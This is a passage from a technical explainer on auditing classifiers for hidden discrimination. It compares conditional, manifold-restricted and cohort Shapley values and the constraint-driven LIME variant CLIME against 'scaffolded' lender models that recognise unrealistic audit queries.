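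An auditor could also leave the sensitive feature out of the distance, though the paper does not test this variant. At a bandwidth of 0.5, this raises the openly biased toy lender's attribution to $G$ from 0.010 to 0.31, but $D$ then gets an attribution of −0.19. Most of the recovered signal comes from splices with $G=0$ and $D=1$, which the scaffolded lender's detector flags.

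## Restricting SHAP to plausible or observed rows

Neighbourhood SHAP sends every distant splice to the model but gives the outputs little weight. Three other methods remove implausible rows from SHAP's calculation. Conditional Shapley fills in the unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones. ManifoldShap discards splices that fall outside a region of plausible rows. Cohort Shapley averages the model's outputs over real rows only. All three keep the Shapley formula and change the payoff $v(S,x)$, the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known.

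*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) uses census data to illustrate the kind of row its method is meant to exclude. If the explained person's marital status is "never married", ordinary SHAP can combine that value with "husband" from the relationship column of a reference row.

### Conditional Shapley values

The conditional payoff is the model's average output among real cases that share the known values:

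$$v_c(S,x)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

This is the expectation that standard SHAP approximates by splicing. For the toy lender's application $(1,1,1)$, the exact calculation is short.

| Known features | $v_c$, openly biased model | $v_c$, scaffolded model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $U$ | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| $D$ | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| $G$ | 1 | 0.95 |
| $D$ and $U$ | 0.9 | 1 |
| $G$ and $U$ | 1 | 1 |
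| $G$ and $D$, or all three | 1 | 1 |

When only $D=1$ is known, 90% of the matching applicants belong to the group, so the openly biased model refuses 90% of them. The scaffolded model refuses the same 90% and a random half of the rest, for a total of 95%.

For the openly biased model, $G$ comes before $D$ in half the orderings and raises the expected output by 0.5. In the other half it comes after $D$ and adds only 0.1:

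$$\phi_G=\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.1)=0.3,\qquad \phi_D=\tfrac12(0.4)+\tfrac12(0)=0.2,\qquad \phi_U=0$$

For the scaffolded model, the coin adds 0.05 unless it comes last in the ordering, so $\phi_U=\tfrac23(0.05)\approx0.033$. Group and district share the remaining 0.467 equally, at 0.233 each. Standard SHAP gave group and district 0.2 each and the coin 0.1, so the decoy coin has lost two thirds of its weight. The remaining weight is justified because the model does decide by coin toss for 10% of applicants.

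If the auditor explains a representative sample of applications and draws the missing values from their distribution given the known ones, the completed rows follow the real population for any coalition. They are therefore as hard to recognise as rows from a perfect generator. This holds only if the auditor has the true conditional distribution, which they usually have to learn from data.

### Learning the conditional distribution

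With a few binary columns, an auditor can average the outputs for the rows that match, but numeric columns rarely match exactly. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019) report in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* that Aas and colleagues instead weight reference rows with a kernel based on Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between columns. They measure distance over the known features, whereas Neighbourhood SHAP measures it over the unknown ones. With only $D=1$ known, the toy lender's reference rows from the same district get full weight, and nine in ten of them have $G=1$, as they should.

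Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) present two learned alternatives in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. One is a variational autoencoder with an extra encoder that accepts incomplete rows. It generates complete rows from the known values, and the auditor averages the audited model's outputs on them. It needs training only once per table and can then be used to audit any model.

The other is a surrogate, a neural network $g$ that sees only the known features and learns to predict the black box's output on the whole row. Its training minimises

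$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl(f(x)-g(x_S)\bigr)^2$$

over real rows $x$ and random coalitions $S$. The best guess under squared error is the conditional average, so a perfect surrogate would equal $v_c$. The auditor has to train a new one for each model. In return, the black box receives only real rows during training and no synthetic queries at all.

Frye and colleagues compared the two by this squared error on test rows. The error can't reach zero, because a few known features don't determine the output. On the drug-use table, which has ten binary features, they could also compute the averages by direct matching.

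| | Splicing | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone (shellfish measurements) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |

On the drug data, splicing has a higher error than direct matching. The autoencoder removes about half of the difference, and the surrogate removes nearly all of it. An auditor who uses the autoencoder therefore still queries rows that only roughly resemble the population, and an informed attacker might learn to recognise them.

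Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) criticize both estimators in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. The autoencoder's rows may not keep the known values they were supposed to match. If the surrogate fits its training rows perfectly, it reproduces the averages over exact matches, and in a table of continuous values a row matches only itself. Then $v_c(S,x)=f(x)$ as soon as any feature is known. The first feature in each ordering gets all the credit, so averaging over orderings gives every feature the same attribution.

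Yeh and colleagues concede that strong regularisation can prevent this. Frye and colleagues tuned their networks on held-out rows, where memorising doesn't help, and the score of 0.0441 on the drug data doesn't look like a collapse. Still, an auditor who sees nearly equal attributions for all features should suspect the estimator before the model.

### Pretrained models for tables

The most accurate estimators often fit a separate regression for each coalition, which is slow. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid the repeated training by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes the training rows as part of its input and predicts outputs for new rows in a single pass. For each coalition, the auditor gives TabPFN the known columns and the black box's outputs, and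 uses its predictions as estimates of $v_c$.

The table shows errors on the same kind of score as above for four of their five datasets. The TabPFN figure is the best of the versions they fitted separately to each coalition.

| Dataset | Features | Model explained | Splicing | Best other method | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, all columns | 8 | smooth regression | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
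| Diabetes | 10 | linear regression | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult | 14 | boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

On Abalone, TabPFN took four minutes where the previous best method took about 12 hours. On Adult, Olsen and Christensen put the time at three days, compared with 35 for the tree-based alternative. (TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the others on ordinary processors, so the times aren't strictly comparable.)

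They describe TabPFN as only marginally worse where it doesn't win. That is fair for Adult but not for Wine, where its error is nearly twice the lowest. Four of the six TabPFN versions scored between 0.142 and 0.145 on Wine, about the same as splicing. TabPFN does poorly there because its predictions are smooth, while a random forest's output jumps. Olsen and Christensen repeat earlier advice to choose an estimator that resembles the model being explained.

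A scaffolded model's output also jumps at the edge of its detector, where the model switches from one rule to the other. An auditor who suspects a scaffold should therefore probably prefer tree-based regressions, despite their drawbacks. This comparison included no scaffolded models, so how well TabPFN would work on one is an open question.

### Hiding sex in census data

Frye and colleagues tested conditional values on a model trained to hide its use of sex. They first trained a neural network on 1994 US census records of about 49,000 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in output when the sex column was flipped. The retrained network gave the same prediction as the original for over 98.5% of people and was equally accurate.

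Standard SHAP, averaged over the data, gave sex a value of zero in the second network. Conditional SHAP explained the two networks similarly, so it still gave sex a nonzero value in the second.

The second network has no detector and no decoy, so this differs from the attack of Slack and colleagues. The network has stopped responding to the sex column and presumably infers sex from other columns, such as relationship, whose values include husband and wife. Standard SHAP's zero for the sex column is therefore correct as a measure of how much the network uses that column. Whether it counts as a failure depends on what the auditor wants to know. The experiment compares averages for two networks, so it doesn't give a detection rate.

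### ManifoldShap

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics wanted the robustness of conditional values without their dependence on correlations. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* they keep SHAP's splices but count only those inside a chosen region $\mathcal Z$ of plausible rows:

$$v_{\mathcal Z}(S,x)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X^*_{\bar S})\;\big|\;(x_S,X^*_{\bar S})\in\mathcal Z\bigr]$$

The auditor needs a classifier to test whether a row lies in $\mathcal Z$. The auditor can then estimate $v_{\mathcal Z}$ by averaging the outputs on the splices that pass, or by drawing splices until one passes. The classifier doesn't need the black box's output, so the auditor can reject a splice before sending it to the lender.

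An auditor can define the region in any of three suggested ways. The first is to train a classifier to separate real rows from altered ones, as Slack and colleagues' attacker does. The second is to keep all rows whose estimated density exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The third is to take the smallest region that contains a fixed share $\alpha$ of the population.

Density is hard to estimate in tables with many columns. The squared error of a kernel density estimate falls in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ for $n$ rows and $d$ columns. With 100 columns, multiplying the number of rows by 2,000 cuts the error by only about a quarter, so the paper suggests an autoencoder instead.

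ManifoldShap guarantees that if two models' outputs differ by at most $\delta$ inside $\mathcal Z$, their attributions differ by at most $2\delta$, regardless of what the lender does outside $\mathcal Z$. The payoff $v_{\mathcal Z}$ is an average of outputs inside $\mathcal Z$, so the two models' payoffs also differ by at most $\delta$. Each attribution is an average difference between two payoffs, which doubles the bound.

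In the toy lender example, suppose the region contains only the rows with $G=D$, which make up 90% of applications. Once $D=1$ is known, the only plausible splices have $G=1$, so revealing either feature raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. The attributions are 0.25 for $G$, 0.25 for $D$ and 0 for $U$. They are the same for the openly biased and the scaffolded model, since the two agree everywhere in the region. As with an overly strict sampler, the restriction removes the decoy along with every row that separates group from district. Widening the region to include the rows with $G\neq D$ brings back standard SHAP, with 0.1 for the decoy. No density threshold gives anything in between, because all the mismatched rows are equally rare.

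### How ManifoldShap performed

The first test used two numeric features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returned the value of the first. An altered version of the model added five times the second feature outside a region that held 99.9% of the data. Among 500 explained points, standard SHAP never ranked the second feature as most important for the original model, but did so for more than half of the points after the alteration. ManifoldShap's share rose from 4% to about 10%. The guarantee implies no rise if ManifoldShap uses exactly the region that the alteration left unchanged, so the increase presumably comes from estimating the region. Conditional SHAP ranked the second feature as most important for over 30% of points even before the alteration, when the model did not use that feature.

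A second test had 100 to 500 features, each pair correlated at 0.9. Standard SHAP ranked the wrong feature first more than 90% of the time, while ManifoldShap ranked the right one first more than 80% of the time. With 50 features, ManifoldShap ranked the right feature first 79.9% of the time using a badly trained density model and 81.0% using the true density. It only checks whether the density exceeds a threshold, so it doesn't need an accurate density estimate.

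The experiments on COMPAS and Communities and Crime followed Slack and colleagues but changed the decoys. Each COMPAS decoy was a copy of the race indicator, with the value set to 0 for a random 10% of African American defendants. It matched race for about 95% of all defendants, so it was more of a proxy than an innocuous column. Across 500 explained rows per table, ManifoldShap ranked race first for most rows and never ranked a decoy first. Standard and conditional SHAP both ranked a decoy first more often than race.

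These results are weak evidence about a real audit, because the defence used the attacker's own detector to define its region. Inside that region the scaffolded model is the biased rule, so the test mostly confirms the guarantee. A real auditor doesn't have the lender's detector. If the lender flags a share $q$ of the splices that the auditor considers plausible, the expected output of a yes-or-no model can be wrong by as much as $q$. The experiments didn't measure how large $q$ would be if the auditor built the region alone, or if the lender knew that region and built a detector for the splices inside it.

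Yeh and colleagues' Joint Baseline Shapley avoids a hard boundary. Its payoff multiplies the output on each splice by the density $p$ of that row:

$$v_J(S,x)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

where $x'$ is a single reference row. A lender's answers on very rare rows then hardly count. The trouble is that the result explains the product $f\cdot p$ rather than the model. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* has a neat counterexample with two independent standard normal features and the model $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model exactly. Their product depends only on $x_2$. A version of the method that averages over many reference rows duly ranked $x_2$ first for all 500 test points, though the model never reads it. That seems too high a price for an audit.

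### Cohort Shapley

Mase and colleagues use no artificial rows. For each feature, the auditor decides which people count as similar to the explained person. With binary features this usually means the same value, and with numeric ones a value within some tolerance. The *cohort* $C_S$ contains everyone similar on all the features in $S$, and the payoff is its average output:

$$v_C(S,x)=\frac{1}{|C_S|}\sum_{i\in C_S} f(x_i)$$

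With no features revealed, the cohort is the whole table. Revealing a feature removes the people who differ on it, and the feature is credited with the resulting change in the average. If people count as similar only when their values are identical, this is the conditional value computed from the rows in the table, so in a large sample it gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0 for the toy lender.

This method requires no training. The auditor needs one output per real row and can reuse them for every explanation, so COMPAS would need 6,172 outputs in total. However, the results depend on the tolerances, which someone has to choose. In Mase and colleagues' *Titanic* example, two ages or two fares counted as similar if they differed by less than a tenth of the column's range.

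The main weakness is that cohorts shrink quickly. If each feature kept 30% of the remaining rows, one or two of the 1,994 communities in Communities and Crime would be left after six features, and probably only the explained one after seven. The other 93 features could then not change the cohort, so each ordering would credit only its first few features. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) notes that with many variables the final cohort is very commonly the explained person alone.

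Mase and colleagues demonstrate the method on the *Titanic* passengers and Boston house prices, but do not test it on a scaffolded model. In principle, a scaffold shouldn't help the lender, because every query is a real row, but the lender could still recognise rows from a file it supplied. The method also works with recorded outcomes in place of new model outputs, so an auditor with a trustworthy log of past lending decisions could compute cohort values from it without sending the model any queries for a scaffold to detect.

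### Should an unused feature receive credit?

The openly biased toy lender never uses the district, but conditional SHAP gives the district 0.2. Critics regard this as a basic error. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* attributes the main argument to Janzing and colleagues, who say an explanation should show what happens when one *sets* a feature to a value. Learning that an applicant has $D=1$ makes $G=1$ more likely, while typing $D=1$ into the form leaves $G$ unchanged. The conditional payoff measures the effect of learning a feature's value, but an audit of the model needs the effect of setting it. Yeh and colleagues cite Sundararajan and Najmi for the complaint that conditional values break natural axioms, including the one that gives an unused feature zero.

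In a real example, Mase and colleagues explained the predicted house price for one Boston neighbourhood. Cohort Shapley gave a large value to the share of land zoned for big lots, although the model hardly used that column. Neighbourhoods with big lots rarely have many poor residents, and the model did use a column for poor residents. Selecting neighbourhoods with similar lot sizes therefore also selected richer ones.

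Splicing also did badly on the same neighbourhood. It ranked the crime rate as the most important feature, while Cohort Shapley ranked it among the least important. Splicing's ranking apparently arose because the model predicted a very low price for one spliced row, which combined values found in no real neighbourhood.

Frye and colleagues accept that conditional values describe the information a feature carries rather than the model's formula, and they consider this an advantage. They also derive an awkward consequence of it. If a model predicts the true probabilities perfectly, the conditional payoff is the probability of the outcome given the known features, however the model works internally, so the explanation describes the data.

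That can be the right subject for a discrimination audit. A lender that drops race from its model and relies on district instead may refuse nearly the same people. Standard SHAP must give race a value of zero, because changing only race in a row doesn't change the model's output. Mase and colleagues point out that cohort Shapley can detect such redlining even if the model's developers never had the protected column. They also warn that a large value is a reason to investigate further, not proof of redlining.

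Consider a second lender that reads only the district. All attributions are for the application $(1,1,1)$, in the order $G$, $D$, $U$.

| Model | Standard SHAP | Conditional or cohort | ManifoldShap, only rows with $G=D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| returns $G$ | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 |
| returns $D$ | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 |
| scaffolded | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.233, 0.233, 0.033 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 |

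If both lenders are honest about their models, standard SHAP is clearly the best of the three at showing which column each one uses. Its advantage depends on answers to rows with $G\neq D$, which it queries far more often than they occur, and the scaffolded lender falsifies those answers. Conditional SHAP resists the decoy better but assigns group membership a value of 0.2 even for the lender that never uses it. An auditor who treats any clearly non-zero value as proof of discrimination would therefore accuse both lenders of discriminating.

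In this table, ManifoldShap separates the lenders less well than conditional SHAP does, although it is presented as a compromise. It guarantees a value of zero for an unused feature only if the region restricts each column separately, for instance age to 18–100 and income to some range. Such a region can't exclude implausible *combinations*, which is the purpose of the defence. In a further test, ManifoldShap behaved much like conditional SHAP when two features had a correlation of 0.99.

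Computing both standard and conditional SHAP values seems sensible. If standard SHAP assigns group membership a value of zero and conditional SHAP doesn't, the model may be using a proxy, or it may be built to hide its use of group membership by ignoring it on implausible rows. The auditor can't tell which from either value alone.

### A perfect proxy

If $G$ and $D$ agree in every application, a lender that returns $G$ and one that returns $D$ give the same answer to every real applicant. Any method that uses only real rows receives identical inputs in both cases, so it must produce identical explanations. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each feature for both lenders.

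Frye and colleagues make the general version of this argument. If real rows satisfy an exact relation between the columns, one can solve it for the sensitive feature and substitute the result into the model. The new model does not take the sensitive feature as an input but gives the same output on all real data.

Standard SHAP appears to distinguish the two lenders, since it assigns 0.5 to whichever feature the model returns. But it relies on querying rows with $G\neq D$, which match no real applicants. A lender that reads $G$ can answer those rows as if it read $D$ without changing any real decision. SHAP then attributes the output to the district, and no further query would expose the switch. The auditor has to inspect the code or the training process to find out which column the model reads.

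The more often the two features disagree, the easier the task becomes. If they agree in a share $a$ of applications, the openly biased lender's conditional attributions at $(1,1,1)$ are

$$\phi_G=\tfrac34-\tfrac a2,\qquad \phi_D=\tfrac a2-\tfrac14$$

The gap between them is $1-a$, the share of applications in which the features disagree. It is 0.1 at 90% agreement and 0.01 at 99%. In a table of 1,000 applications, the 0.01 gap would depend on about ten people.

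### Small groups

These methods have the least evidence about small groups, which may be the ones an audit is most concerned with. Suppose the protected group makes up 2% of the toy lender's applicants and the auditor keeps the most typical 97%. The region may then contain no members of the group. ManifoldShap can't explain their refusals, because it requires the explained row to lie in the region. For everyone else, all the permitted splices have $G=0$, so the openly biased model approves all of them and each attribution is zero. The audit would then miss that the model refuses every member of the group.

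A region that keeps a share $\alpha$ of the population excludes at most $(1-\alpha)/s$ of a group with population share $s$. At $\alpha=0.99$, a 2% group could lose half its members. At $\alpha=0.999$, the setting in most of the synthetic tests, it could lose at most 5%. But a larger region also admits more of the splices that a lender can recognise. Before using a region, the auditor should count how many members of each group it excludes.

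Conditional and cohort values keep the group but are averaged over few rows. In a table the size of German Credit, a 2% group has 20 members. If half of them share one further feature with the explained person, the cohort has ten. If the model refuses about half of such people, the average has a standard error of about 0.16, larger than the 0.1 gap between group and district in the toy example.

Autoencoders and surrogates can use information from other rows, which reduces the noise but may make the small group look like the majority. As with a GAN, their training barely penalises errors on so few rows. The errors reported by Frye and colleagues and by Olsen and Christensen are averages over all test rows, so they can be low even when the estimates for a small group are poor.

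Rare groups also limit how robust conditional values can be. If two yes-or-no models disagree on a share $\eta$ of real rows, their conditional payoffs can differ by as much as $\eta/P(X_S=x_S)$. In a case like the census experiment, where the models disagree on 1.5% of people, the payoff for a group of 2% could change by as much as 0.75. Yeh and colleagues count this sensitivity as a weakness, and claim that even accurately computed conditional values can be manipulated where data are sparse. For an audit, the sensitivity is partly a strength, because if a lender changes its decisions for three quarters of a small group, the explanation for that group should change too. With a method that weights rows by their density, it would barely change.

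## Restricting LIME's samples with logical constraints

ManifoldShap needs a classifier to identify plausible rows, but sometimes the auditor already knows some of the rules these rows must satisfy and can write them down. For example, a client whom the bank has never called cannot have a date of last call. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black-Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022) turn such rules into a logical formula and let LIME query only rows that satisfy it. They call the tool CLIME.

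Shrotri and colleagues credit Deutch and Frost (2019) with the idea of letting the user supply constraints. Deutch and Frost use linear inequalities to guide a search for counterfactuals, the smallest changes to a row that change the model's output. Their search alters the row first and then moves it back into the allowed region. According to Shrotri and colleagues, this may never converge and works only for some kinds of model. CLIME draws rows that satisfy the constraints from the start, and it needs only the model's outputs.

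### From a table to a formula

The running example is a table of bank clients, from which a model predicts whether a client will subscribe to a term deposit. Deutch and Frost proposed four integrity constraints for it, meaning rules that keep a row consistent:

- A client has had no previous contacts if and only if the time since the last contact is undefined.
- A client has had no previous contacts if and only if the outcome of the last campaign is unknown.
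- A student is unmarried and younger than 35.
- A client with an "admin" job has secondary education.

CLIME then explains a row in four steps.

1. It describes each row with Boolean variables, which are either true or false. Numeric columns become bins, as in default LIME. The student rule becomes $\text{student}\Rightarrow(\lnot\text{married}\land\text{under 35})$, and the full formula $\varphi$ joins all the rules with "and". If each job has its own variable, $\varphi$ must also state that a client has exactly one job, because "student" and "admin" are otherwise unrelated variables.
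2. A sampler draws solutions of $\varphi$, that is, assignments of true and false that break no rule.
3. CLIME converts each solution into an ordinary row and sends it to the black box. Where a variable stands for a bin, it picks a random number from that bin.
4. It fits LIME's weighted linear function to the outputs, with a limit on the number of features.

Step 2 is the hard one because an ordinary logic solver stops at the first solution it finds and doesn't spread its solutions evenly. CLIME instead uses one of two samplers, WAPS or UniGen3. WAPS gives every solution exactly the same probability. UniGen3 can handle larger formulas but is only *almost uniform*. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$, each solution's probability may be above or below the uniform value by a factor of up to $1+\varepsilon$. For example, if a formula has 1,000 solutions and the tolerance is 0.1, every allowed row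 has a probability between 1/1,100 and 1.1/1,000.

The constraints changed the explanation for a randomly chosen client. Without them, the five most important features were call duration, housing loan, number of previous contacts, outcome of the last campaign and time since the last contact. The last three partly restate whether the bank had contacted the client before. With the constraints, only time since the last contact remained of these three. The number of calls in the current campaign and personal loan replaced the other two.

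### Allowed rows can still be unrealistic

A logical formula can permit or forbid a row, but it cannot express that a row is rare. For the toy lender, if the formula permits rows where group $G$ and district $D$ don't match, half of the samples are mismatched, as in plain LIME, and if it forbids those rows, no query can separate the effect of $G$ from that of $D$.

Even when every rule is true, uniform sampling can badly misrepresent the population. Suppose each of the three contact columns in the bank table has four possible values, one of which means "never contacted". The rules allow one combination for new clients and $3^3=27$ for the others. If nothing else restricts these columns, new clients make up 1/28 of the queries, or 3.6%, even if they are 80% of the bank's clients. A scaffolded model could then discriminate against all new clients and no one else. Its bias would affect 80% of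 real clients but only 3.6% of the queries, even though each query looks ordinary.

Shrotri and colleagues say that it is straightforward to extend the method to weighted sampling, where some solutions are more likely than others. The software may be easy to extend, but the auditor still has to find the right weights, which means learning the distribution of the data, as CTGAN-LIME uses a neural network to do.

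Some rules are also doubtful. The one about "admin" jobs seems to describe only a tendency, since some clerks presumably have a university degree. If some real clients break the rule, the audit never sends the model a row like theirs. Before adding such a rule to the formula, the auditor should count how many rows in the real data break it, and how many of those belong to the protected group.

### Measuring how well the explanation fits

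CLIME also measures how well its linear explanation $g$ reproduces the black box $f$. *Fidelity* is the share of allowed rows on which the two give the same yes-or-no label:

$$\rho=\frac{\#\{\text{allowed rows on which } g \text{ and } f \text{ agree}\}}{\#\{\text{allowed rows}\}}$$

A formula with a few dozen variables can have billions of solutions, so CLIME estimates $\rho$ from a sample. The estimate $\hat\rho$ comes with a guarantee:

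$$\Pr\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)\rho\le\hat\rho\le(1+\varepsilon)\rho\bigr]\ge 1-\delta$$

The user chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and the failure probability $\delta$. The tolerance is relative, so if the true fidelity is 0.9 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the estimate may fall anywhere from 0.81 to 0.99.

The number of samples needed to estimate a fidelity $\rho$ to a given relative precision grows roughly with $(1-\rho)/\rho$, so estimating a fidelity of 0.01 takes about 900 times as many samples as estimating one of 0.9. An exact estimate isn't needed when an explanation's fidelity is too low to be useful, so CLIME first checks whether the fidelity clears a threshold $\gamma$, and stops if it doesn't.

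The size of that first sample follows from a short calculation. Take $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$. The check should reject a fidelity of $\gamma-\varepsilon=0.8$ or less and pass a fidelity of $\gamma+\varepsilon=1$. The almost-uniform sampler, here with a tolerance of $\varepsilon/2$, can distort both numbers by a factor of 1.05. A true 0.8 can look like 0.84, which is 0.06 below the threshold. A true 1 can look like 0.952, which is 0.052 above it. The smaller margin, $\nu\approx0.0524$, decides the sample size:

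$$N=\frac{1}{2\nu^2}\ln\frac1\delta=\frac{1}{2\times0.0524^2}\ln 20\approx546$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of $N$ independent yes-or-no results misses its expected value by more than $\nu$.

The guarantee doesn't cover values between 0.8 and 1, where the check may pass or fail. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 narrows this range to 0.85–0.95 and raises the sample to about 2,081. An explanation that passes then needs further queries for the two-sided estimate, all of which the lender sees.

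Shrotri and colleagues timed the method on 150 formulas from earlier work on certifying explanations. On average, it ran 7.5 times faster than ApproxMC, a tool that estimates how many solutions a formula has. The approach in that earlier work also had to translate the model into a formula, which an outside auditor cannot do.

### The bank and census scores

Shrotri and colleagues tested how constraints affect fidelity by training ten random forests on the bank table and explaining 100 predictions from each, all for clients the bank had never contacted before.

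| Allowed rows | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| no constraints | 0.90 |
| the four integrity constraints | 0.89 |
| integrity constraints, and only clients never contacted before | 0.98 |

The integrity constraints alone made no real difference. Fidelity improved when the user restricted the samples to new clients. This constraint also fixes the three contact columns, so they no longer appeared in the explanations, although unconstrained LIME had often listed them. That helps a user who already knows the client is new. But if the model rejects people *because* they are new, no explanation restricted to this region can show this.

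The gain in fidelity from 0.90 to 0.98 may also come from imbalanced predictions among the allowed rows. If a model predicts "will not subscribe" for 98% of them, an explanation that ignores every feature and always predicts "no" has a fidelity of 0.98. The article does not report the fidelity of such an explanation.

The same pattern appears in a census example, where the model predicts who earns more than $50,000. Explanations restricted to men without a college degree had an average fidelity of 0.68, which rose to 0.98 when the user also required that capital gains and losses be unknown. This region is unsuitable for an audit of sex discrimination because it contains only men.

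### High fidelity does not expose a scaffolded model

Shrotri and colleagues state that an accurate fidelity score cannot detect the deception. The explanation may describe the outputs correctly, in which case the fault lies in how the owner built the model.

The toy lender's scaffolded model, a majority vote of $G$, $D$ and the coin $U$, makes the point with numbers. Its unweighted linear fit over all eight rows is

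$$g=0.5\,G+0.5\,D+0.5\,U-0.25$$

This gives 1.25 or 0.75 when at least two features are 1, and 0.25 or −0.25 otherwise. With a cut-off of 0.5, $g$ predicts all eight answers correctly, so its fidelity is 1. The explanation would therefore receive the best possible certificate, even though it gives a coin flip the same influence as group membership.

The fidelity score also weights all allowed rows equally. In the bank example, where new clients make up 3.6% of the solutions, an explanation could be wrong about every new client and still have a fidelity of 0.964.

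### Why LIME rarely samples nearby

For its defence, CLIME uses a different constraint, a formula that allows only rows within a small *Hamming distance* $h$ of real ones. The Hamming distance between two rows is the number of features on which they differ. Shrotri and colleagues reasoned that it should be hard for a detector to distinguish a real row from one that differs from it in only one or two features.

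Plain LIME rarely produces such rows, because it changes each feature independently. Suppose a table has ten binary features and each flips with probability one half. Of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ equally likely results, $1+10+45=56$, or 5.5%, differ from the explained row in at most two features. With 20 features, the count is $1+20+190=211$ out of 1,048,576, or 0.02%. LIME's default sample of 5,000 queries would therefore include about 273 nearby rows for the smaller table and one for the larger.

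The problem is worse for numeric columns, which LIME splits at the quartiles by default. A random draw therefore lands outside the explained row's bin three times in four. With ten such columns, only 0.04% of queried rows differ from the explained row in two or fewer bins.

LIME's default proximity weights fall too slowly with distance to make up for this. In the table of 20 features, a query at distance 2 has a weight of 0.91, and a typical query, at distance 10, still has a weight of 0.64. Discarding distant rows doesn't help either if the sample size is fixed, because LIME would have to draw about five million rows to get 1,000 within distance 2.

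*GLIME* identifies a similar problem when LIME explains images. LIME samples the corners of a box that stretches from the picture being explained to a reference picture, and these samples lie too close to the reference.

With a constraint on the distance, an auditor can generate nearby rows directly. Simple cases don't require special software, since a program can instantly list all 211 rows within distance 2. A sampler becomes useful when the auditor combines the distance constraint with other rules or allows a larger $h$.

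### The recidivism experiment

The formula in the experiment allows only rows within distance $h$ of *each* of the explained row's three nearest neighbours in the data. This is stricter than allowing any row within $h$ of the explained row, and it presumably moves the queries closer to rows that describe real people.

The difference matters at small $h$. Take ten binary features and three neighbours that each differ from the explained row in a different single feature. At $h=2$ the formula allows 12 rows: the explained row, the ten rows that differ from it in one feature, and the row that differs from it in exactly the three features where the neighbours differ. By comparison, 56 rows differ from a single centre in at most two features. If two of the neighbours differ from each other in more than $2h$ features, no row satisfies the formula.

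Shrotri and colleagues built scaffolded models following Slack and colleagues, on discretised versions of the same three tables, and generated 200 explanations at each distance. For COMPAS, which they call the recidivism data, with one decoy feature, the results were:

| Explainer | Feature ranked first |
|---|---|
| plain LIME | the decoy in all 200 explanations |
| CLIME, $h=2$ | race in 60% |
| CLIME, $h\ge5$ | the decoy almost always |

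So the constraint turns a complete failure into a detection rate any auditor would notice. With 200 explanations, the 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. It is still well below the 99.9% that CTGAN-LIME reached on COMPAS against an equally unprepared attacker, although the two experiments prepared the table differently. The article includes only this one plot for a scaffolded model. The results for German Credit and Communities and Crime are in the appendix of its full version.

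The toy lender suggests one reason the rate stops at 60%. The table gives the coefficients of $G$, $D$ and $U$ in an unweighted linear fit to all rows within distance $h$ of the explained application.

| $h$ | Application $(1,1,0)$ | Application $(1,1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.625 | 0.625, 0.625, 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

As with a very narrow kernel, the closest queries expose group and district for $(1,1,0)$ but not for $(1,1,1)$, where the coin matches the biased decision. Increasing the distance to $h=2$ is enough to rank the coin first for $(1,1,0)$.

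### The change of top feature as a warning

The top feature changed from race to the decoy as $h$ grew, and Shrotri and colleagues propose treating such a change as a sign of an adversarial classifier. An auditor would run CLIME at several distances and compare the rankings. In their control, a non-adversarial classifier on the same table, how often each feature ranked first barely changed with $h$. The openly biased toy lender's coefficients are also constant across distances, at 1, 0 and 0.

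The auditor can use the test without knowing which feature the owner is hiding. But one control model cannot show how often the test flags honest models, which might happen for ordinary reasons. For example, a lender's model might use income for employed applicants and savings for everyone else, with all three features coded as 0 or 1. For an employed applicant with high income and high savings, the fit at $h=1$ gives income a coefficient of 1 and savings 0, while the fit over all rows gives each 0.5. The coefficients differ even though the model is honest, because it has a branch and some distant rows fall on the other side of it.

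A scaffolded model also has a branch, so the alarm can only show the auditor that one exists. The auditor should be suspicious if the model switches behavior for rows with combinations of values that hardly any applicant has, because it is hard to think of a legitimate reason for treating those rows differently. The audit has already recorded every query and answer, so the auditor can inspect the flagged rows directly.

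### A detector trained on nearby rows

Shrotri and colleagues say the detector has a blind spot at small distances. Their experiment supports this for detectors trained on LIME's samples, few of which are that close. They concede that more sophisticated attacks may be possible and do not report a test with an informed attacker.

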